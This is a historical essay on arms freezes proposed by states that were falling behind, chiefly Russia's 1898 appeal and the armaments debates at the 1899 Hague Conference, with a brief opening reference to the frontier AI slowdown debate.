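# Arms freezes proposed by states that were falling behind, from the 1899 Hague Conference to the AI slowdown debate

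## What an arms freeze is and when a state gains from one

An arms freeze is an agreement between rival states to add nothing to their existing forces, or to stop developing a weapon or technology, from a given date. Russia proposed one to the other powers in 1898, when it was short of money and behind in artillery, and governments have since proposed freezes on battleships, nuclear tests and missiles. Most of these proposals failed, but a few led to treaties, including the naval treaty of 1922 and the Soviet-American missile agreement of 1972. Since 2023 people have debated a similar halt, or at least a slowdown, for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

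Rivals often suspect that a state proposing a freeze is losing the arms race and wants it to stop, and sometimes they are right. But this suspicion confuses being behind with falling further behind, and a state can be far behind and still have good reason to keep building.

### The terms

The clearest example of a plain freeze is an American offer that failed. In 1964 the United States proposed to the Soviet Union that both countries keep their long-range nuclear bombers and missiles, and their defences against such weapons, at existing numbers and types, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter on the American debate of the 1980s.

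A moratorium is a freeze for a limited time, and one side may declare it alone. *How to control?*, a teaching unit on arms control from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, gives the example of Russia and the United States, which each stopped testing nuclear weapons in this way after the Cold War. Two states can also agree to a freeze with a time limit. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger describes the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles as a five-year freeze.

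A ratio limit fixes forces in a set proportion instead of at their present level. The 1922 treaty limited the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, according to a naval history page at Kansas State University.

A freeze's scope is what it covers, which may be numbers, budgets, testing, deployment or research. The 1922 treaty covered battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have.

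The leading power is the state that is ahead on the weapon a freeze would cover, and the trailing power is the state that is behind on it, regardless of their strength in other areas. A state can lead on one weapon while trailing on another. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, which had more warheads and bombers.

### Level and trend

Suppose State A has 100 units of a weapon and adds 10 a year, while State B has 60. The level is the size of the gap today, 40 units in A's favour. The trend is whether that gap would grow or shrink without a freeze, which depends on how fast B builds.

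Suppose state A has 100 weapons and adds 10 a year, while state B has 60. If B adds 5 a year, then in five years A has 150 and B has 85, and the gap has grown from 40 to 65. A freeze today would hold the gap at 40, so B gains from one. If B adds 15 a year instead, it has 135 after five years, the gap is down to 15, and three years later it is gone. In that case A gains from a freeze today and B should refuse, although B starts equally far behind in both cases.

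| | A after five years | B after five years | Gap | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze today | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| B adds 5 a year | 150 | 85 | 65 | 57% |
| B adds 8 a year | 150 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| B adds 15 a year | 150 | 135 | 15 | 90% |

If B adds 8 a year, the gap widens but B's force grows as a share of A's. A freeze would then help B if the difference matters more, and hurt it if the proportion does. The same is true at any rate between 6 and 10 a year. Neither measure is always the right one, but proportion probably matters more for fleets that expect to fight each other, and the naval powers did bargain in proportions in 1922. Negotiators can also offer a ratio limit to a trailing power that is catching up. A limit of 5:4, for example, would let B build 20 more units while A stood still.

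Governments act on a forecast of the trend, and the forecast can change quickly. American policy on missile defence is an example, as the historian John Maurer describes it in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that the United States could build far better defences than the Soviet Union, and at first they insisted that any agreement allow all twelve planned American sites. Then, in August 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase of the programme, and the vice president's vote saved it. Laird and Packard began to support a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. Once they came to think that Congress would pay for four, their department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. They changed position because their estimate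 of how much the United States would build had changed, while their confidence in American technology stayed the same.

So a state that thinks itself ahead can want a freeze too, if it expects its lead to shrink.

### The cost of keeping up

The second motive is money. Suppose that each unit costs 1 million, and that A's government has 1,000 million a year to spend while B's has 200 million. Adding 10 units a year takes 1% of A's budget, and adding 15 takes 7.5% of B's. A freeze would end B's chance to catch up, but it would also free a much larger share of B's budget than of A's, so B might well accept. B may also be unable to keep building at this rate. If it can pay for 15 units a year for three years but needs eight years to catch up, it will never draw level, even though it is gaining on A now.

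Cost has been a motive for past proposals. The historian Geoffrey Best explains in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that Russia in 1898 was trying to modernise its industry and found the cost of arms harder to bear than its main rivals did. Cost can motivate richer states too. In the mid-1960s, President Lyndon Johnson sought to avoid a race in missile defences partly because of the cost, while he was paying for the Vietnam War and a large domestic programme.

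Money also helps explain why states sign freezes. If only the gap between them mattered, two governments with the same forecast would never agree to one, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. But both can save money, and both may fear war. They can also trade a limit on one thing for a limit on another, or make different forecasts, each expecting the freeze to favour itself. Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation in 1921, saw a gain even in a treaty that kept his navy smaller than the American one, because the Americans would have to shrink the fleet that threatened Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes this alongside the view of Japanese moderates that an arms race would weigh heavily on the economy.

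### Two objections

The lock-in objection is a trailing power's complaint that a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. The Soviet Union gave this reason for turning down the American offer of 1964. The Reagan administration made the same objection in March 1982, when members of Congress called for a mutual nuclear freeze. Reagan rejected the proposal, saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". Opponents of the freeze pointed out that the Soviets had deployed three new land-based intercontinental missiles in ten years and the United States none, and that a freeze would now stop the American programmes meant to correct this, including the MX missile and the B-1 bomber. On their account, the United States was behind but about to catch up, like B when it adds 15 a year.

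Supporters of the freeze answered that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, so a freeze would not lock in inferiority. The National Academies presented both counts. The two camps disagreed about the balance largely because they chose to count different things.

The objection is strongest where the trailing power is actually catching up. If B adds only 5 units a year, a freeze keeps it 40 units behind instead of letting it fall 65 behind. Even then, B might have an honest reason to refuse. A permanent freeze takes away its chance to speed up later, when new factories open or a new government finds the money, and B may value that chance highly. A time limit weakens the objection but does not remove it. If B adds 15 units a year, a five-year moratorium delays equality from the eighth year to the thirteenth.

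The lost-advantage objection is a leading power's complaint that a freeze would stop it from using or extending its lead. The objection is strongest for weapons that nobody has deployed yet, because the state that expects to deploy them first sees only what it would give up. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium says this is why states have rarely limited a weapon in advance. It counts the Outer Space Treaty as the only such agreement still in force since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Negotiators can sometimes meet the objection by narrowing a freeze's scope. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in 1972, restricted the testing and deployment of missile defences but allowed research short of testing, and it let either side withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that these terms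 allowed American officials who wanted to keep their technical lead to accept the treaty as a way to hold off the Soviets until a better time to build.

### How a rival reads the offer

A government that receives a freeze offer has to guess at the motive. The kindest reading is that the proposer wants relief because it is tired, poor or frightened of the cost. Even then, the government may not accept. If the proposer is about to run out of money, the government can refuse and wait for it to slow down without an agreement.

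More often, probably, the first suspicion is that the proposer wants an advantage. When the Tsar's proposal arrived in 1898, ministers asked themselves and each other, in Best's words, "what was in it for Russia?" States that stop building on their own, without asking for anything in return, also draw this suspicion. They may be sincere, or they may be hiding technical trouble or discouraging a rival's efforts until they are ready to start again from a better position. A state can seek an advantage in good faith, since anyone who thinks that particular aggressive states cause wars can reasonably believe that an agreement which keeps those states weaker keeps the peace.

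A state may also propose a freeze as propaganda, expecting a refusal and hoping that the public, at home or abroad, will blame whoever refuses. Private citizens who call for a freeze can be suspected of propaganda too. In November 1982 Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the American freeze movement, which most accounts trace to a 1980 memorandum by Randall Forsberg, the director of a small research institute in Massachusetts. Detail is a rough test of whether an offer is serious, since a proposer who wants an agreement has to say what the freeze covers, when it starts, and how each side would check the other. The test is unreliable, because a government can fill a propaganda offer with detail and a sincere offer may start out vague.

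A single offer can fit all three readings, and different ministers in the same cabinet may well hold different ones.

### Scope and the animals in the zoo

The best-known account of how an agreement's scope decides whom it favours is a fable that Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told his constituents on 24 October 1928. He was defending an arms understanding between Britain and France, and told it "in order not to give offence to anyone". The International Churchill Society prints the fable under the title *August 24, 1928* (1928), but a press dispatch from London, the Australian and N.Z. Press Association's *Mr. Churchill's Fable*, confirms the October date.

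The animals in the zoo decide to disarm and hold a conference. The rhinoceros speaks first. He calls the use of teeth barbarous and asks for a ban on them, but says horns must stay because they are mainly defensive. The buffalo, the stag, the porcupine and the hedgehog side with him. The lion and the tiger defend teeth and claws as honourable and ancient weapons, and the smaller cats support them. Then the bear proposes banning both teeth and horns. He says animals that quarrel could give each other a good hug, and nobody could object to that. The others are deeply offended, the turkey panics, and the argument grows so heated that the keepers have to coax the animals back to their cages.

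The bear's proposal has the widest scope and looks the fairest, since it covers both parties' favourite weapons, but it would leave him the strongest animal in the zoo. A proposal with a wide scope can still favour one side, depending on what it leaves out.

Critics of the comprehensive nuclear freeze made much the same complaint in the 1980s. The proposal covered the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft that carry them, but not non-nuclear air defences or anti-submarine weapons. The critics argued that the Soviets could keep improving both until American bombers and submarines, frozen at their existing standard, became vulnerable. The House of Representatives added air defences to its own version in May 1983. This answered part of the complaint but drew a new objection, that such a broad agreement would be much harder to verify.

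The main simplification in the example of A and B was to assume one weapon and identical units. The teeth and horns in the fable have no common measure. Best observes that schemes for equal reductions usually fail because of this problem, and he asks how many Serbian soldiers are equivalent to one Tomahawk missile. A government can therefore seek a freeze that covers the weapons in which it is falling behind and leaves out those in which it is ahead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that when the two superpowers froze their missile numbers in 1972, the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each.

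### Which offers to compare

A test of the idea that freezes come from states that are falling behind must include offers from states that were ahead, because a list of only trailing proposers would support the idea whether or not it was true. The useful cases are those in which a government proposed a halt or limit to its rivals, the rivals answered, and enough evidence survives to determine who led and whether the gap was growing or shrinking. These cases include Russia's call of 1898; the British offers to limit naval building between 1906 and 1913, when Britain had the world's largest navy; the American plans of 1921 and 1964; and the Soviet proposals on atomic weapons, tests and missiles from 1946 to the 1980s.

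States that were behind but never proposed a freeze leave little trace in the diplomatic record, so even a carefully chosen set of cases will tend to miss them. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how often proposers were behind than of how often states that were behind proposed a freeze.

Motive and effect also need separate judgements, because a selfish proposer can offer terms that save both sides a great deal of money, and a sincere one can offer terms that lock a rival into second place. The evidence for motive is what officials wrote to each other before the offer went out, and it is often incomplete. Best, for example, can only guess that the Tsar's motives were mixed. Judging effect means comparing the forces that a freeze left, or would have left, with those that the trend would have produced. Where a freeze succeeded, its effect is harder to establish than its motive,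 because nobody can observe the arms race it prevented.

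## Why Russia called for an arms freeze in 1898

Russia's appeal to the powers began as an idea for a private deal with Austria-Hungary over field guns. The Russian war minister wanted both countries to do without a new kind of artillery that neither could easily afford. The finance minister thought Austria would never agree and suggested appealing to every government instead.

### The new field guns

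By 1898 France and Germany had re-equipped their armies with improved field guns, of which the French 75 mm was the most advanced. When an older gun fired, the recoil threw the whole carriage backwards, and the crew had to push it back into place and aim again. On the French gun, the carriage stayed almost still while the barrel slid back, and a mechanism of oil and compressed air returned the barrel to its position. A trained crew could fire about fifteen shots a minute, several times the old rate, so soldiers called such guns quick-firing.

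Re-arming the Russian field artillery would have cost 120 million roubles, according to Brzeziński's Polish article on Russia and arms limitation, *Rosja a sprawa ograniczenia zbrojeń na konferencji haskiej w 1907 r* (1981). That was about 320 million francs at the exchange rate of the time, or about two-fifths of Russia's army budget for 1898, which *The Czar and Disarmament*, a note by an economist of the period, puts at 770 million francs. The state budget had little room for this. Defence took between a quarter and a third of it in peacetime, a larger share than in any other great power, according to Stepanov's *Финансисты и генералы* ("Financiers and Generals").

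Russia had more soldiers than the other powers but was behind in guns. According to the *Official Messenger*, the Russian government's gazette, Russia had more than a million soldiers in peacetime, against 589,000 in France, 585,000 in Germany and 365,000 in Austria-Hungary. But Russia spent 772 francs a year on each soldier, while Germany spent 1,162 and France 1,633. Some of that difference must reflect lower prices and pay in Russia, but the lower spending also left less for equipment.

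### A deal between two laggards

General Aleksei Kuropatkin, the war minister, suggested in a memorandum to Tsar Nicholas II dated 11 March 1898 that Russia officially approach Vienna and offer a mutual halt to spending on new equipment. *Great Britain and the First Hague Conference* (Kaplan, 1973) describes the memorandum, drawing on a 1936 article by the historian Thomas Ford. The Russians had learned that the Austrian general staff was preparing to introduce guns modelled on the French 75. If Austria bought them, Russia would have to buy them too. Austria's finances were little better than Russia's, and Kuropatkin hoped that the prospect of saving millions would be enough to persuade Vienna.

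He reasoned that the balance between the two countries would be the same whether both bought the guns or neither did, but buying them would leave both poorer.

But the calculation left out Germany, Austria's ally, which had already re-armed. Kuropatkin could answer that Russia's ally, France, had also re-armed, so the two pairs would balance in a general war. That is true only if the French guns are firing at the German ones. If Germany sent a large part of its army east, Russian troops would face new guns with old ones, which a pact with Austria would have stopped Russia from replacing. Brzeziński writes that the project failed because it would have condemned the Russian army to stay behind the armies of other states.

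The Tsar liked the suggestion all the same and sent the memorandum to Sergei Witte, his finance minister, and Count Mikhail Muraviev, his foreign minister.

### Witte's objection

Witte, finance minister since 1892, opposed the plan because of what Austria would conclude from it. He did so even though he regarded military spending as waste and wanted every spare rouble for industry and the Trans-Siberian Railway.

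The earliest account used here is *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), a summary in New Zealand's *Wairarapa Age* of a report by the St Petersburg correspondent of the London *Daily Telegraph*. In this version Witte said that Austria was sure to refuse, which would discredit Russia and the minister who had made the offer, and that the offer would look like proof that Russia's finances were in poor condition. Kaplan adds that Witte feared other powers might decide Russia was close to insolvency and refuse the loans it needed to industrialise.

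E. J. Dillon, a British journalist and close friend of Witte's, later published a fuller version of the argument. If the Austrian government believed Russia was nearly bankrupt, it would have a good reason to keep buying guns, since it could force Russia to spend money it did not have. Or the Austrians might suspect that Russia was saving on artillery to pay for a secret enterprise against them. They would refuse in either case. Only Dillon reports the second suspicion, so it is less certain than the worry about credit, which appears in all three versions.

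Witte proposed instead to invite all the powers to discuss limiting their arms. This would avoid singling out Austria, and Russia would not have to admit that it was short of money for one particular gun. But it also brought in France and Germany, which had already paid for their new artillery and had the least reason to accept a halt. Witte seems to have known this. According to Dillon, he doubted that the powers would put off ordering guns, and mainly wanted to get Austria talking about disarmament while it was still deciding whether to buy them. If so, the purpose had changed from reaching an agreement to delaying Austria's purchase.

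### The council and the first circular

The ministers then met in a special council. Kuropatkin presented his plan, Witte attacked it, and Muraviev and his deputy, Count Vladimir Lamsdorff, sided with Witte. The council rejected the pact with Austria. Muraviev then produced a draft circular to the powers based on Witte's suggestion, and everyone present approved it. Dillon credits Lamsdorff with the final text.

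On 24 August 1898 (12 August in the Russian calendar), Muraviev handed the circular to the foreign diplomats at their weekly meeting. He proposed a conference of all the governments represented in St Petersburg on ways to secure a lasting peace and limit the growth of armaments. The full text, which *The Czar and Disarmament* prints in English, doesn't mention Austria or artillery, but one complaint closely matches Kuropatkin's problem. Muraviev wrote that governments were spending millions on weapons that seemed irresistible today and that "a single new discovery will to-morrow render valueless".

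The circular also had no start date for a freeze, no list of the weapons it would cover and no method of checking compliance, so readers could interpret it as they liked. Many pacifists understood it as a call for disarmament, although the Russians were asking only for a halt, or at most a limit, to the growth of arms, as an article in the Dutch review De Gids pointed out in 1926.

### How far to trust the story

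Dillon's version is the liveliest and needs the most caution. He despised Muraviev, and he got the story from Witte, whom it portrays as the only clever man involved. Dillon was also the *Daily Telegraph*'s correspondent in St Petersburg, so the 1907 newspaper report is his own earlier account and does not independently confirm the later one. By 1907 Witte had lost office and had little reason to be kind to the Tsar.

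Dillon had also changed his mind. Kaplan quotes him writing in November 1898, a few months after the circular, that no reasonable person could doubt the Tsar's seriousness, although Dillon suspected that the political advisers had supplied the idea. Dillon later concluded that the author of the scheme had meant to deceive Austria and help the Russian war minister get ahead of future enemies. His own account does not support that. Kuropatkin proposed that both sides should go without the guns, and a freeze that keeps two states equal gives neither an advantage over the other. The charge fits Witte's idea of keeping Austria talking a little better, but only if Russia meant to buy guns in the meantime, and nothing in Dillon's account shows that it did.

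Sources other than Dillon also support this outline. Brzeziński cites Witte's memoirs and documents on the origins of the conference, which the Soviet journal *Krasnyi Arkhiv* printed in 1932, for both the proposed pact and the cost of re-arming. There is therefore good evidence that Kuropatkin's plan existed, but much less for what Witte privately intended, and Witte's own statements conflict.

The accounts also differ on how far Austria had gone. Dillon says both empires were hesitating and had not improved their guns. Kaplan says the Austrian staff was preparing to introduce improved guns, and Best says Austria was already equipping its army with them. The difference affects how to classify Russia's offer. If Austria was undecided, the two empires were equally far behind and Russia wanted only to save money. If Austria was about to buy, Russia was about to fall behind Austria as well as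 Germany, and a freeze would have prevented that. Kaplan's account is probably nearest the truth. It explains why the memorandum was urgent and why Kuropatkin thought an offer to Vienna could still work, which he would hardly have thought if the Austrians had already paid for their guns.

### Bloch, the Tsar and the Far East

Russia may also have had other motives, and contemporaries suggested several. The Tsar may have been influenced by *The Future of War*, in which Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway magnate, argued that modern weapons had made war between great powers pointless, because the armies would wear each other down until the old European order collapsed. Nicholas had met Bloch and took the danger seriously, according to Showalter, in *Hague Conferences*. The British journalist W. T. Stead, who campaigned for the conference, said that the Tsar had told him of Bloch's influence.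 Best reports, from a colleague with contacts in the Russian archives, that the Tsar had certainly seen a copy of the book and that Witte had probably given it to him. If so, Witte brought the Tsar both Bloch's argument and the argument about money. Bloch's influence may explain why Nicholas was willing to put his name to a world appeal, but it does not explain why the discussion began with Austrian field guns.

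The case that the Tsar acted out of idealism rests partly on family tradition. His grandfather Alexander II had called conferences on the conduct of war in 1868 and 1874. Kaplan accepts that Nicholas was genuinely interested in peace but denies that the idea was his. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Причины и предпосылки российской инициативы по организации Гаагских конференций мира*, a Russian article on the reasons for the initiative, give more weight to his upbringing and advisers. They also list Russia's growing economic lag behind Britain, France, Germany and the United States among the causes. They want to restore Russia's reputation as a peacemaker, which they think Western and Soviet historians have slighted, and they say little about the guns. They do record that the pacifist novelist Leo Tolstoy called the Tsar's proposal hypocrisy.

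Russia's later behaviour counts somewhat against the idealist reading. In 1904 and 1905 Japan destroyed most of Russia's modern warships, and Russia fell from third place among the world's navies to seventh by tonnage. When the government drew up a programme for a second Hague conference in April 1906, it insisted on keeping arms limitation off the agenda. Brzeziński explains that Russia wanted to rebuild and had no use for a discussion of limits. The Tsar, discouraged by the failure of 1899, had almost lost interest. Istyagin, a Russian historian who worked from archives, concludes that after the war Nicholas personally opposed any attempt to limit arms. Russia was thus further behind at sea in 1906 than in 1898, yet it now opposed a freeze. A disappointed idealist might have done the same, but so would a government that had wanted a halt only while it could not afford to catch up.

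Russia's expansion in the Far East is harder to interpret because it supports two opposite explanations. In March 1898, the month of Kuropatkin's memorandum, Russia leased Port Arthur, an ice-free harbour in northern China, and it was building a railway across Siberia towards the Pacific. Money saved on guns in Europe could pay for expansion in Asia. The offer would then be something like the hidden venture that Witte expected the Austrians to suspect. Showalter adds that Russia wanted other states to recognise its recent gains in China.

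Witte gave the opposite account. In April 1899 he told Prince Radolin, the German ambassador, that he expected no important agreement from the conference. He said he had supported the proposal, which he called charming and idealistic, to discredit the officials who favoured an adventurous policy in China and the Near East. Kaplan finds this more enlightening than another of Dillon's explanations, that Russia wanted to look peaceful to attract foreign loans. French investors were already buying every Russian bond on offer, with their government's encouragement. Still, Witte was talking to a rival power's ambassador a few weeks before the conference opened, and he had reason to present himself as the cautious man in St Petersburg.

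The evidence best supports a financial motive. In Brzeziński's summary, financial difficulty drove the government to look for a way to spend less on arms without weakening Russia's military power. The cost of the guns explains when the proposal arose and why it at first extended only to Austria. The Tsar's hopes and Bloch's warnings may explain why it became a public campaign for peace, and why Nicholas stayed with it as long as he did.

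### The second circular

By the winter the appeal was in trouble. Muraviev issued a second circular on 30 December 1898, which was 11 January 1899 in the western calendar. (*The Czar and Disarmament* has 13 January, but the Russian calendar was then twelve days behind.) He admitted that the political outlook had changed and that several powers had increased their armaments since August, and asked whether they still thought the moment right for a conference. He then set out a programme of eight points:

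1. Add nothing to land or sea forces, or to their budgets, for a fixed term, and discuss how to reduce them later.
2. Introduce no new firearms of any kind, and no powders stronger than those in use.
3. Restrict the high explosives already used in land war, and ban dropping projectiles from balloons.
4. Ban submarine torpedo boats in naval war, and build no new warships with rams.
5. Apply the Geneva Convention of 1864, on the wounded, to war at sea.
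6. Protect vessels that rescue the shipwrecked.
7. Revise the unratified Brussels declaration of 1874 on the customs of war.
8. Accept mediation and voluntary arbitration in principle.

This offer was much more definite than the August one, and its scope would have suited Russia fairly well. A freeze on troop numbers would have kept Russia's peacetime army the largest in Europe, and a freeze on military budgets would have held Germany and France to sums below Russia's own. The offer would have helped Russia less at sea. Brzeziński believes the Russians also hoped to reduce the weight of the British navy, but Britain was spending about three times as much on its fleet as Russia was, and a freeze would have kept that ratio in place.

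The second point was closest to Kuropatkin's original concern, but the word "new" was ambiguous. If it meant new to the army concerned, Russia could not have adopted quick-firing guns, and Germany would have kept its lead for as long as the agreement lasted. If it meant a type that no army yet had, Russia could have copied the French gun once it found the money, while the leading armies could not have moved on to anything newer. Muraviev did not say which he meant.

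The last four points had little to do with arms limits. According to Гликман's *Гаагские мирные конференции 1899 и 1907 годов* (2018), Fyodor Martens, an international lawyer in the Russian service, drew up the conference programme. Its later items followed work that he and other lawyers had been doing since the 1870s. These items also gave governments that opposed any limit on arms a reason to attend. Muraviev excluded all questions about political relations between states and existing treaties, and he asked that the conference not meet in the capital of a great power.

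The Russians soon stopped pressing the first points. France, which wanted new weapons to face Germany, objected to any limits, and Kuropatkin's own ministry warned that Russia would need more and better arms against Japan and Turkey. Before the conference opened, the Russian government assured the French that it would adopt no disarmament measures, according to a separate entry in *Hague Conferences*.

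## How the other powers answered Russia at The Hague in 1899

By the spring of 1899, most of the governments that had accepted Russia's invitation expected the armaments talks to fail, and at least one minister was already thinking about who would be blamed.

### First reactions

Kaiser Wilhelm II thought Russia was short of money. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, quotes him on the "heavy drain on the resources" of the Russian Empire, which kept it from matching the other powers. He seems to have been largely right about Russia's motive. He agreed to take part, but said he would "keep my dagger at my side during the waltz". According to Best, he disliked doing anything important at another ruler's suggestion, and Germany agreed to come partly to avoid isolation and abuse in the foreign press. Austria-Hungary, which Kuropatkin had originally wanted to approach,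 followed Germany's lead.

The British took two months to accept. Lord Salisbury, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary, first found out what other governments would do, then asked for a reply "in properly sympathetic terms" that would stay rather vague. He expected that finding a formula acceptable to all the European powers would be "a very arduous task". Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office expert on Germany, called the Tsar's appeal "silly rubbish". When the Russian programme arrived in January, George Goschen, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote to Salisbury that he saw impossibilities in every line. He expected each power to try to make another look responsible for "the inevitable collapse", so the British would have to behave as if the proceedings were serious. Anderson's *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference* prints his letters.

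The British War Office warned that the conference might be a ruse to weaken the British navy until a coalition of European powers could challenge it. It also argued that better weapons shortened wars, citing 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and only 21 so far in the nineteenth. This is poor evidence, since much besides weapons had changed in five hundred years. British politicians were slightly more hopeful in public. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the Commons on 13 April 1899 hoped that the conference would check "this terrible competition in armaments" but admitted that he was "not sanguine".

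The Russians had already reassured their ally France in private. The United States accepted early. John Hay, the secretary of state, told the American delegates to leave troop numbers to the Europeans, because American forces were so small for the size of the country that a limit hardly concerned them. Andrew White, who led the delegation, later wrote that no body so large had ever met "in a spirit of more hopeless skepticism".

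### The two drafts

The conference opened on 18 May, the Tsar's birthday, with delegates from 26 states. The committee on armaments began debating the freeze on 23 June. Its president, the Belgian statesman Auguste Beernaert, asked whether an agreement should cover men, money or both, how governments would fix and verify the numbers, and what would happen to navies and colonies.

The Russians answered with two drafts, one by Colonel Gilinsky for armies and one by Captain Scheine for navies. The German jurist Wehberg (1921), in *The Limitation of Armaments*, printed both. Gilinsky asked the powers to agree:

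- for five years, not to increase the number of troops that each kept in its home territory in peacetime;
- to fix, if possible, the number of peacetime troops for every power, leaving out colonial troops;
- for the same five years, to keep military budgets at their present size.

Scheine proposed that each government choose a total for its naval budget and not raise it for three years. Each would also publish in advance the tonnage of warships it planned to build, the number of officers and men in its navy, and its spending on coastal fortifications.

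Gilinsky's draft included no way to check troop numbers. Scheine's was better in this respect, because rivals could at least compare published figures with the ships they saw in the yards. But his limit was loose. He told the delegates that a government could start from a budget somewhat higher than its current one, and that Russia would exceed its own by about 10 per cent. If only Russia had added 10 per cent, Britain's naval spending would have dropped from about 3 times Russia's to about 2.7 times. If every government had added 10 per cent, the ratios would have stayed the same and all of them would have spent more. Russia was thus asking for a ceiling with room for its own planned growth. Kaplan explains that Witte's plans for the Far East at the time included a stronger Russian fleet there.

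Gilinsky said that there was "no selfish interest" in the Russian proposal. *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, by the American delegate Holls (1900), records his argument that Russia called up between 26 and 29.5 per cent of its young men while other states took at least twice that share, so Russia had the most room to grow and would be giving up the most. Russia did have the most room to add men, but it was short of money, and a freeze would have spared it the cost of calling up more.

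At the next meeting Gilinsky added that Russia would treat its troops in Central Asia and in the Amur region, on the border with China, as colonial troops, which the freeze would not cover. This made the offer much less attractive to Japan, because the freeze would have applied to its army at home while Russia could add soldiers on the nearby mainland.

### Schwarzhoff's reply

The German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, spoke next and did the most damage to the Russian plan. Replying to a Dutch general, Den Beer Poortugael, who had spoken strongly in its favour, he began by denying that arms were ruining the German people. He said Germans were getting richer every year and regarded military service as a patriotic duty. According to The Spectator, a London weekly, the delegates "sat thunderstruck", and the plan to limit armaments was understood to have failed already.

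The magazine also gave Schwarzhoff the obvious answer that half a million men in barracks produce nothing, so a country can grow rich while its army still costs it a great deal. He had shown only that Germany could afford the arms race, which gave it less reason than Russia to stop.

His technical argument was better. He said a government cannot measure an army by counting its soldiers, because its strength also depends on length of service, the training of reserves, fortresses, railways and even schools. Gilinsky accepted the point about railways, agreeing that a country that could not move troops quickly to its borders would need a much larger army. Russia was in that position, which made a freeze on men alone risky for Germany. If Russia built more railways during the five years, its million soldiers would become more dangerous while the German army stayed the same size.

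Schwarzhoff also objected to leaving out colonial troops. Countries overseas could not limit their armies, he said, if the colonial forces that threatened them were exempt. This was probably his strongest argument, since it closely matched Japan's position. Gilinsky could only reply that he hoped the delegates could find wording to satisfy most governments.

Gilinsky had pointed out that Germany already fixed the size of its army for several years at a time. Schwarzhoff finally replied that the German law in force provided for an increase every year until 1902 or 1903, so Germany could not keep the same number of troops for even two years running, and that the German five-year period would not match the international one. This was his weakest objection, since parliaments can amend laws and the powers could have set Germany's limit at the level planned for 1903, much as Scheine was willing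 to let each navy start from a higher budget. Gilinsky thought the difficulty could be overcome, but Germany showed no interest in trying.

Germany was ahead of Russia in weapons and railways, so its refusal looks like a lost-advantage objection. But its peacetime army was much smaller than Russia's and was growing, so on troop numbers Schwarzhoff was making a lock-in objection.

### Armies in the middle of reform

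Baron Bildt, who represented Sweden and Norway, objected openly that a freeze would lock in existing inequalities. He said the Russians were treating modernised armies the same as those that were out of date or in the middle of reform, and armies that could attack the same as those that could only defend. Swedish and Norwegian conscripts served for only a few months, and a freeze would have left the reorganisation of both armies half-finished.

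This is a good objection to an equal freeze, but exemptions could have answered it. A few small armies could have finished their reforms without alarming Germany or Russia. The Dutch proposed something similar for rifles, and Sweden and Norway voted for it.

The naval draft failed for another reason. Delegates from Britain, France, the United States, Portugal and other states said their governments could not promise to limit budgets because parliaments voted the money. Wehberg noted that several leading international lawyers later rejected the reasons given for turning down the draft. Governments could sign a treaty and then ask their parliaments to approve it, as they did with other treaties. The German parliament had already made commitments on the army that bound it for years. The objection applied least to the Tsar, who had no parliament, and this may have made other governments more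 wary of promising what he could promise alone.

### Rifles, guns and powder

A committee of officers had meanwhile been discussing limits on the weapons themselves. For rifles, the Russians proposed a minimum weight of 4 kilograms, a minimum calibre of 6.5 millimetres and a bullet of at least 10.5 grams. They would have capped muzzle velocity at 720 metres a second and the rate of fire at 25 shots a minute. They also wanted to ban automatic loading and bullets that exploded or expanded.

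Schwarzhoff objected to several items on this list. Six countries, including Germany, already had rifles lighter than 4 kilograms and would have to make them heavier. The speed of a bullet depended partly on the powder, which the delegates had already decided to leave unrestricted. The rate of fire depended on the soldier as well as the rifle. Better drafting could have fixed nearly all of these faults, and he admitted that 720 metres a second was a possible limit. Only the Netherlands, Persia, Russia and Bulgaria voted for the list.

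The Dutch offered simpler terms. States would keep their existing types of rifle for five years but could improve them. Schwarzhoff asked who would decide when an improvement had become a new type. An honest government would have to show each new model to its rivals and ask for their consent, which he thought hardly possible. This was a real verification problem, but the last version of the Dutch plan also answered complaints like Bildt's by letting states with antiquated rifles adopt existing models. Ten delegations voted for it and eight against, but it failed because the eight were Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, France, Britain, the United States, Japan and Turkey. Russia was the only large military power in favour.

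Most of the votes that Wehberg recorded followed the same pattern. (Sweden and Norway voted as one.)

| Proposal | For | Against | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing rifle types, final Dutch version | 10 | 8 | for |
| Ban automatic rifles | 9 | 6 | for |
| No high-explosive shells for field guns | 10 | 11 | for |
| No new explosives | 9 | 12 | for |
| No radical change in naval guns | 6 | 8 | for |
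| Ban submarines | 4, and 5 more if unanimous | 9 | abstained |
| Freeze field guns | 0 | not listed | not in favour |

The last vote concerned guns, the weapon that had prompted Russia's initiative, and not even Russia supported a freeze. The delegates first had to decide whether states that were behind could adopt the best guns already in use, which Muraviev's circular had left open. Only six delegations said yes, and Russia was not among them. A ban on copying would have left Russia with its old guns, but permission to copy would not have saved it money either, because Austria could then buy the French gun and Russia would have to follow. Kuropatkin's plan had made sense as a bargain between two states that were both behind, but it failed when offered to everyone.

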